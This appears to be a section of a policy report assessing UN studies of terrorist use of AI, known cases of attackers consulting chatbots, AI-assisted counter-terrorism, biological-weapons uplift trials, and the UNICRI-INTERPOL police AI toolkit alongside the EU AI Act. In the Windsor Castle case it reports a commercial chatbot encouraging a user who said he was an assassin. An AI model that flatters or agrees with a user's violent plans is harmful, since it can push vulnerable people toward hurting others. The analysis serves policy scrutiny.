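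UNICRI and UNCCT wrote their scenarios to help readers imagine how terrorists might use AI, and the scenarios do this well. But the scores make it easy to treat them as forecasts, and detail makes a story more convincing even as it makes the events less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

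### Intention and capability

UNICRI and UNCCT assess the threat using a standard test from security analysis, in which a threat combines intention and capability. They found little of either, and by early 2021 there was no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly to improve an attack.

Their evidence that terrorists intend to use AI is thin. A 2016 video showed Islamic State with a car that had mannequins in the seats, but somebody was steering it by remote control. In 2018 British prosecutors said that two of the group's supporters had planned to use a driverless car in an attack. A video that another supporter circulated in 2020 shows fear of AI more than a wish to use it, since it claimed that facial recognition could identify people with covered faces and help the authorities stop plots.

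UNICRI and UNCCT considered whether AI would suit terrorists. They used criteria from Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, who argues that terrorists want new weapons to be accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable and effective. AI did not necessarily meet these criteria in 2021, whereas guns and explosives had met them for more than a century. AI did better on some of Cronin's other criteria, such as being useful in many settings and strengthening other technologies.

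They also judged capability to be low. Islamic State's hackers mostly ran other people's programs, often without understanding them. But a group without skills can pay for them. In 2020 a Russian activist reportedly bought access to Moscow's facial recognition system for 16,000 roubles, about $200, and received a detailed record of her own movements. Groups can also learn quickly. Islamic State took less than a year to go from showing an interest in drones to using them.

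On this evidence, the test should have produced a low threat estimate. UNICRI and UNCCT instead recall that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a failure of imagination, and they recommend erring on the side of caution. That is sensible advice for planners, because some precautions cost little and a missed attack could do great harm, but it is weaker as an assessment of the threat. If evidence of interest is worrying and a lack of evidence is also a reason for caution, no finding could have lowered the estimate. UNICRI and UNCCT seem to have seen this danger, since they also warn against "over-hyping the level of threat".

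A larger problem is that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made much of their account of AI obsolete. They describe existing systems as "narrow", each built for a single task, and stress the time and money it takes to develop one, citing an estimate that 87 per cent of data science projects never reach production. By contrast, a chatbot user only has to type a question. Chatbots meet all of Cronin's first criteria except perhaps effectiveness. It now matters more how much help one person can get from a system that anybody can use than whether a terrorist group can build its own.

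### What terrorists and lone attackers have done

Propaganda is the best-documented terrorist use of AI, as UNICRI and UNCCT expected. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation that works with internet companies, said it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. Days after Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of the group released a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. At the July 2026 event, the EU's counter-terrorism envoy described an AI-generated image of a kitten wearing an explosive belt, with a message glorifying martyrdom. She said one person without technical skills could now make in minutes what had once taken a propaganda cell.

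These numbers show that propaganda has become easier to make, but they don't measure whether it recruits more people. Five thousand items is also a small number compared with the 26 million pieces of terrorist content that Facebook had removed over a two-year period before the 2021 study.

The attackers known to have used AI in preparing violence have mostly acted alone:

- On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend", which encouraged him when he told it he was an assassin.
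- On 1 January 2025, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only public information and warnings.
- In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which the FBI called an act of terrorism. Investigators found that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him the materials.

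The men in the two American cases seem to have used AI as a search engine, and nobody has shown that either would have failed without it. Chail's case is further from the 2021 study, in which UNICRI and UNCCT feared that terrorists would run chatbots to find and recruit followers. No group was behind Chail's chatbot, which was a commercial product that agreed with him.

AI companies may also see warning signs before the police do. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about violence, but decided at the time that the messages did not justify contacting the police. The killings were not classed as terrorism, but a company could face the same decision about a terrorist.

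Officials often describe a more advanced threat than these cases support. The co-chair of another UN session said extremists were increasingly using AI and other tools for recruitment, financing, planning "and attacks themselves", according to a UN transcript. At the July 2026 event, India's ambassador said the threat had moved from propaganda to "AI-enabled operational ecosystems". His source was an AI model's summary of the past six months, which he had requested and read aloud. A Nigerian official reported that Islamic State's West African branch was using armed drones, but did not say AI guided them.

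The think tank Habtoor Research says AI-enabled terrorism has entered an "experimental phase". That is a fair description of propaganda and of the questions lone attackers ask chatbots, but no publicly known terrorist attack resembles any of the three scenarios from 2021.

UNICRI and UNCCT thought that terrorists might find it easier to attack other people's AI systems than to use AI themselves. In one of their examples, an artist walked through Berlin in 2020 with 99 mobile phones and made Google Maps report a traffic jam. Terrorists could use the same trick to send crowds towards an attack or delay ambulances. Speakers at UNICRI's December 2025 event, *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism*, warned that attackers could corrupt the data or models that counter-terrorism agencies rely on. There is no well-documented case of terrorists doing this.

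### Using AI against terrorists online

The companion study, UNICRI and UNCCT's *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is an introduction for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. Japan funded it. It describes six uses of AI: predicting terrorist activity, spotting signs of radicalisation, detecting false information, removing terrorist content, countering extremist messages and sorting large amounts of data. It also covers obstacles, including human rights concerns, biased data, false alarms and uncertainty over whether courts would accept evidence produced by AI.

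In his 2022 lecture, McCarthy drew a distinction missing from his essay on predictive policing. According to the OSCE Academy in Bishkek, he presented forecasts about individuals as ethically, legally and technically problematic, and forecasts about the behaviour of whole groups as more promising. But he also presented AI as a way to use what people read and search for to find those at risk of radicalisation, so that somebody could intervene, and this too involves forecasts about individuals.

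Such a tool would probably flag far more innocent people than plotters, because so few people plan violence. Suppose that 100 of a country's 10 million internet users are planning violence, and that the tool catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. These errors might be tolerable if a flag led to an offer of counselling, but not if it led to a police visit. Oostrom-Kwok reports in *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters* that Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, has warned that AI surveillance without proper safeguards creates new risks.

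Language makes the errors worse in the region the study covers. A superintendent from India's Central Bureau of Investigation told the July 2026 event that Hindi, the country's most widely spoken language, makes up only about 0.1 per cent of text on the internet. Many Indians also switch between languages as they speak. A system trained mostly on English will have more trouble telling a threat from a joke, or propaganda from a journalist quoting it.

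### Biological weapons

UNICRI's interest in AI and CBRN weapons predates *Algorithms and Terrorism*. UNICRI's AI page lists a November 2016 item on big data, AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The terrorism study has only a short passage on the subject, about biological weapons aimed at people with particular genes. UNICRI and UNCCT suggest that AI and biotechnology together might make such weapons possible, and worry that genetic data is becoming easier to obtain. They also say that scientists do not know how to target an ethnic group this way, and that trying would require advanced skills and equipment. None of the scenarios the panel scored involved a biological weapon.

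The passage focuses on an exotic danger and neglects a more ordinary one. Researchers and AI companies have since worried more that AI could help someone with little training produce a known biological agent.

The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) applies the same test of intent and capability, and states that terrorists have wanted CBRN weapons but have not managed to create them. This overlooks Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Aum's attempts to use biological weapons failed even though it had money, laboratories and trained scientists, which suggests that practical skill is a greater obstacle than information.

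In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of whether AI can supply that skill. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit.

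This is much better evidence than an expert vote because it measures what people did. However, only about four people in one group and five in the other finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect. The models also dated from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are considerably stronger.

Developers have since become more cautious. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons.

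These classifications are compatible with the trial's results, because Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with older models, whereas a developer has to choose safeguards before it knows who will use a new one. The companies also set their own thresholds and judge their own products, so van der Veer's warning about interests applies to them too, though a company might gain from underestimating the danger as well as from overestimating it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

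## The UNICRI and INTERPOL toolkit for responsible police use of AI

UNICRI also works with INTERPOL on the police's own use of AI. The main result is the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, or AI Toolkit, a set of guides and questionnaires for forces that are considering AI or already using it. Using it is voluntary, and forces assess themselves.

### From the Singapore meeting to the toolkit

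UNICRI and INTERPOL held their first global meeting on AI and policing in Singapore in July 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), their report of the meeting, credits McCarthy and an INTERPOL colleague with "substantive support" in its acknowledgements. The report describes policing as gathering, processing and acting on information, much as McCarthy does at the start of his 2019 essay, so he may have drafted some of it.

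The report is more favorable to automation than the toolkit is. Its examples of interesting uses include a fully autonomous tool to identify and fine online scammers. It also compares AI to the car, which police in the early 1900s could use without understanding how it worked. The comparison is weak because AI can tell an officer whom to stop, which a car cannot do. In the later toolkit, INTERPOL and UNICRI generally advise against highly autonomous systems and want officers to know enough to question a result.

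At a second meeting in July 2019, participants asked for a statement of principles and for an outside global body to advise police on ethics and help audit their systems. INTERPOL and UNICRI published the results in *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* (2020). Its chapter *The Ethics of AI* explains that they preferred a toolkit to guidelines or regulations because they wanted to encourage police to use AI well. They feared that "raising concerns regarding implementation" would undermine social acceptance. They also decided that the toolkit should "under no circumstances" be binding.

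A group of experts began advising on the toolkit in November 2020, and the European Union funded the work. INTERPOL (2023) announced the launch on 8 June 2023. *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (INTERPOL, 2024) describes the revision of early 2024, which added examples and more advice on AI strategy.

It is hard to tell what McCarthy himself contributed to the toolkit, because its recommended citation names only UNICRI and INTERPOL. In *UNICRI* (2025), an interview with the Azerbaijani news agency Report, he speaks of what "we" tried to do and calls the introductory guidance the most valuable part. Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* attributes much of the toolkit to Cansu Canca, who directs responsible AI practice at one of the university's institutes.

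### Seven resources and five principles

The toolkit has seven parts and a user guide.

| Resource | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation | Explains basic terms and the opportunities and problems of AI in policing |
| Principles for Responsible AI Innovation | Defines the five principles and gives examples |
| Organizational Roadmap | Describes the culture, staff and procedures a force needs |
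| Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire | Helps senior officers score how well prepared their force is |
| Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook | Guides a project team from planning to use |
| Risk Assessment Questionnaire | Scores the harm a particular system could do |
| Technical Reference Book | Covers data requirements and ways to measure performance |

The five principles come from INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), and the questions below are simplified from their *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024).

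| Principle | Meaning | A question for the force |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obeying the law, including human rights law | Is this the least intrusive way to achieve the purpose? |
| Minimisation of harm | Preventing or reducing harm to people and communities | How accurate must the system be before we accept it? |
| Human autonomy | Protecting people's capacity and right to govern themselves | Can a person check or stop the system's output? |
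| Fairness | Treating people justly and without discrimination | How can somebody challenge a result or obtain compensation? |
| Good governance | Keeping records, allowing audits and assigning responsibility | Who is responsible for each decision? |

INTERPOL and UNICRI chose "minimization of harm" over "do no harm" because they accept that some harm can be justified. If the harm interferes with human rights, the interference must have a legal basis, serve a legitimate goal, and be necessary and proportionate.

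Fairness is the least settled of the five principles, because each force has to define "fairness" and "unfair bias" for its own system. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score showed that reasonable definitions can conflict, so a force's choice of definition could determine whether its system counts as fair. McCarthy's 2019 essay called for fair tools without offering a way to measure bias, and the toolkit only partly provides one.

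### Searching CCTV for a missing child

Suppose a police force is thinking of buying face recognition software to search CCTV for missing children. It would have to complete the toolkit's exercises well before it needed the software, since a missing child may be in danger within hours. The force and its scores are invented, but the scoring rules come from the toolkit.

The force starts with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). Each respondent scores 57 statements about culture, people and processes from 0 (untrue) to 4 (very true). INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that at least two people complete it and that the force use the more conservative result. The head of technology gives the force 46 points out of 72 for culture, 40 out of 84 for people and 31 out of 72 for processes. The legal adviser gives it 41, 33 and 24. The adviser's scores are lower,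 so the force uses them, which puts it at level 3 of 5 for culture and level 2 for people and processes.

Forces at level 2 typically try out selected uses of AI in a controlled environment, while face recognition first appears in the description of level 4. A force at level 2 would therefore be wise to train staff, set up oversight and test face recognition software on volunteers before buying it. But INTERPOL and UNICRI set no minimum level for face recognition, so the force could buy the software without taking these steps.

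The questionnaire also awards many points for good intentions. Eleven of the 18 statements on culture are about what the force understands, considers important or is prepared for. A force that gave itself full marks for these and zero for everything else would score 44, enough for level 4 on culture.

Next, the project team turns to the workbook. Its legal questions apply to the child's case as follows:

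- Searching CCTV interferes with the privacy of everybody the cameras recorded, including other children.
- The force needs a law that permits the search. If there is no clear legal basis, INTERPOL and UNICRI say it should not buy or use the system.
- Finding a missing child is a legitimate goal, but trying out the software on the public is not.
- The search is necessary only if officers could not find the child without it, for example by watching the footage themselves. It must stop once the child is found.
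- To keep the search proportionate, officers should begin with cameras near the last sighting and the hours after it.

The team must also decide how accurate the software has to be. INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that some systems are more than 99 per cent accurate in ideal conditions but less than 80 per cent accurate with poor images, which CCTV often produces. In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST also found that false matches were more common for children than for middle-aged adults.

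If the cameras recorded 20,000 other people and the software wrongly matched one in 1,000, officers would have 20 false matches to check. They could raise the threshold for a match, but this would make the software more likely to miss the child. A low threshold may be reasonable here, provided a trained examiner checks every match, as the facial recognition guide that McCarthy co-wrote requires. A low threshold would be much harder to defend in a search for a suspect, because a false match could lead to an arrest.

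At the end of the planning exercise, a manager chooses whether to proceed, stop, or improve the plan. INTERPOL and UNICRI suggest that people who did not answer the questions should judge whether the project meets each principle, but these people can work for the same force. The two organizations also tell forces to end a project that does not work, even if they have already spent money on it.

### Scoring the risks

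INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) has 24 pairs of questions. For each risk, the project team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A result of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The table applies this rule to four of the risks and two versions of the plan.

| Risk | Live search of every city camera | Recorded footage near the last sighting |
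|---|---|---|
| False matches harm somebody | 4 × 4 = 16, extreme | 2 × 3 = 6, medium |
| Data collection affects privacy | 5 × 4 = 20, extreme | 5 × 2 = 10, high |
| Poor training data leads to discrimination | 3 × 4 = 12, high | 2 × 3 = 6, medium |
| People cannot challenge a result | 3 × 3 = 9, high | 1 × 3 = 3, low |

An extreme risk calls for urgent action, which can include redesigning the system or giving it up. The force should therefore abandon the live search. The recorded search is much better, but three of its four risks are still above low. INTERPOL and UNICRI say that a force should accept only low risks and reduce medium, high and extreme ones to low.

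This rule is stricter than it looks. A severe impact scores 4, so even a very unlikely severe harm rates as medium (1 × 4 = 4). Any search of CCTV is certain to affect the privacy of passers-by, so its likelihood is 5 and its risk score is at least 5, which is also medium. Read literally, the rule would make the force drop even a brief, careful CCTV search for a missing child.

INTERPOL and UNICRI probably did not intend this. The *Principles* describe a station where face recognition checks travellers against a list that includes missing persons, and deletes the faces that do not match. They present this as a way to limit the harm, but the system could not get a low score for privacy either.

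In practice, a force is more likely to be too lenient than too strict. The project team does the scoring, and a team that wants the software and faces a nearly impossible target has a strong reason to choose lower scores. If it rates the likelihood of harm from false matches as 3 instead of 4, the live search's score falls from 16 to 12 and the risk is no longer extreme. The questionnaire defines a likelihood of 3 as "a fair chance" and 4 as "a substantial probability", without giving figures.

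### Uptake and AI-POL

According to Northeastern University, thousands of officers have trained with the toolkit, and Canca led a session for 60 American police chiefs.

The follow-up project, AI-POL, also has EU funding. According to the European Union (2026), it supports police agencies in Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman, and its plans include help with readiness assessments and AI strategies, workshops on counter-terrorism, and two pilot projects on public trust. In October 2025, McCarthy said a first course for police leaders would begin the following month and described it as a sort of "AI 101".

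There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the toolkit has changed what police do. Training figures don't measure this, because an officer can finish a course and then buy the same system as before. Better evidence would be a list of forces that changed or cancelled a project after using the questionnaires, with their scores before and after. AI-POL could produce such a list for five agencies if they agreed to publish their assessments.

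### What the public wants

UNICRI surveyed 670 people on six continents between November 2022 and June 2023 and published the results in *Not Just Another Tool* (2024). People who trusted their police were more likely to support police use of AI. Respondents were cautiously optimistic, especially about using AI to investigate serious crimes, but they worried about privacy, discrimination and decisions made in real time. The sample averages about 110 people per continent, so it is a weak measure of opinion in any one country.

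In a much larger British survey, CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025), 61.3 per cent of 10,114 people supported police use of AI. But according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, fewer than 20 per cent thought there was enough accountability already, and three quarters wanted mandatory accountability processes in place before police use it. The toolkit is voluntary, so it does not meet that demand.

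UNICRI's later *Transparency in Action* (2026) advises police to disclose their use of AI, involve the public before deciding whether to adopt a system, and go beyond the legal minimum. It also advises forces to admit mistakes and ensure that supplier contracts don't block disclosure. This advice addresses much of McCarthy's 2019 complaint about secrecy. But police may still withhold operational details, and they need to publish impact assessments only "when appropriate". A force could therefore tell the public that it had assessed a system without revealing the scores.

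### The case against a voluntary toolkit

The main objection to the toolkit is that it is not binding on police. A police force that wants an AI system answers the questions, scores the risks and makes the decision itself, and it faces no consequences if it ignores the result. It can then say that it followed guidance from the United Nations and INTERPOL, which may make a bad system look respectable. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) similarly warns that technology companies' ethical commitments can become a substitute for law.

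INTERPOL and UNICRI reply that they never meant to replace the law. They state in the workbook that it does not override legal obligations and that its legal questions are no substitute for a full, independent legal assessment. INTERPOL adds that member countries had asked for guidance and that national authorities "retain full autonomy" over their use of AI.

This is a good defence of publishing the toolkit. Neither UNICRI nor INTERPOL can legislate for the world's police, and a force with no AI law to follow is better off with these questions than with only a supplier's sales material. The questions could lead a well-meaning chief to cancel a bad purchase.

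McCarthy told Report that an "early and honest self-assessment" was the first crucial step, but the toolkit cannot make a police force assess itself honestly. It recommends outside audits without requiring them, and it does not create the global body that participants requested in 2019. The risk of dishonest assessment is greatest where courts and journalists have little power to challenge the police. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates two of the AI-POL countries, Kazakhstan and Oman, as "not free". INTERPOL and UNICRI could reduce the risk without any new law by helping only forces that agree to publish their assessments.

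### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of the toolkit's advice into law. Besides banning certain predictions about individuals, it lists high-risk uses, which for police include most face recognition searches, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, and profiling in criminal investigations.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Police must assign trained staff to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using most such systems, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify a supervisory authority of the results. For face recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police where the requirement would be disproportionate.

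These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European police force could therefore use face recognition for several more years before it had to meet all these requirements, though data protection law already applies.

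Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, one of which is a targeted search for a missing person. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start the search and request approval within 24 hours. In the example of the missing child, someone outside the force would therefore have to approve a live search, whereas under the toolkit a manager inside the force could decide alone.

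Under the Act, police still write their own assessments of the effect on rights, but the assessment is compulsory and a regulator can investigate and order changes. The Act requires less openness from police than UNICRI asks for, because they register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see.

The list of high-risk uses generally excludes the place-based forecasting in McCarthy's 2019 essay if the software does not profile individuals. A European police force that buys such software must still obey data protection and equality law, but answering the toolkit's questions about bias, accuracy and redress is optional.
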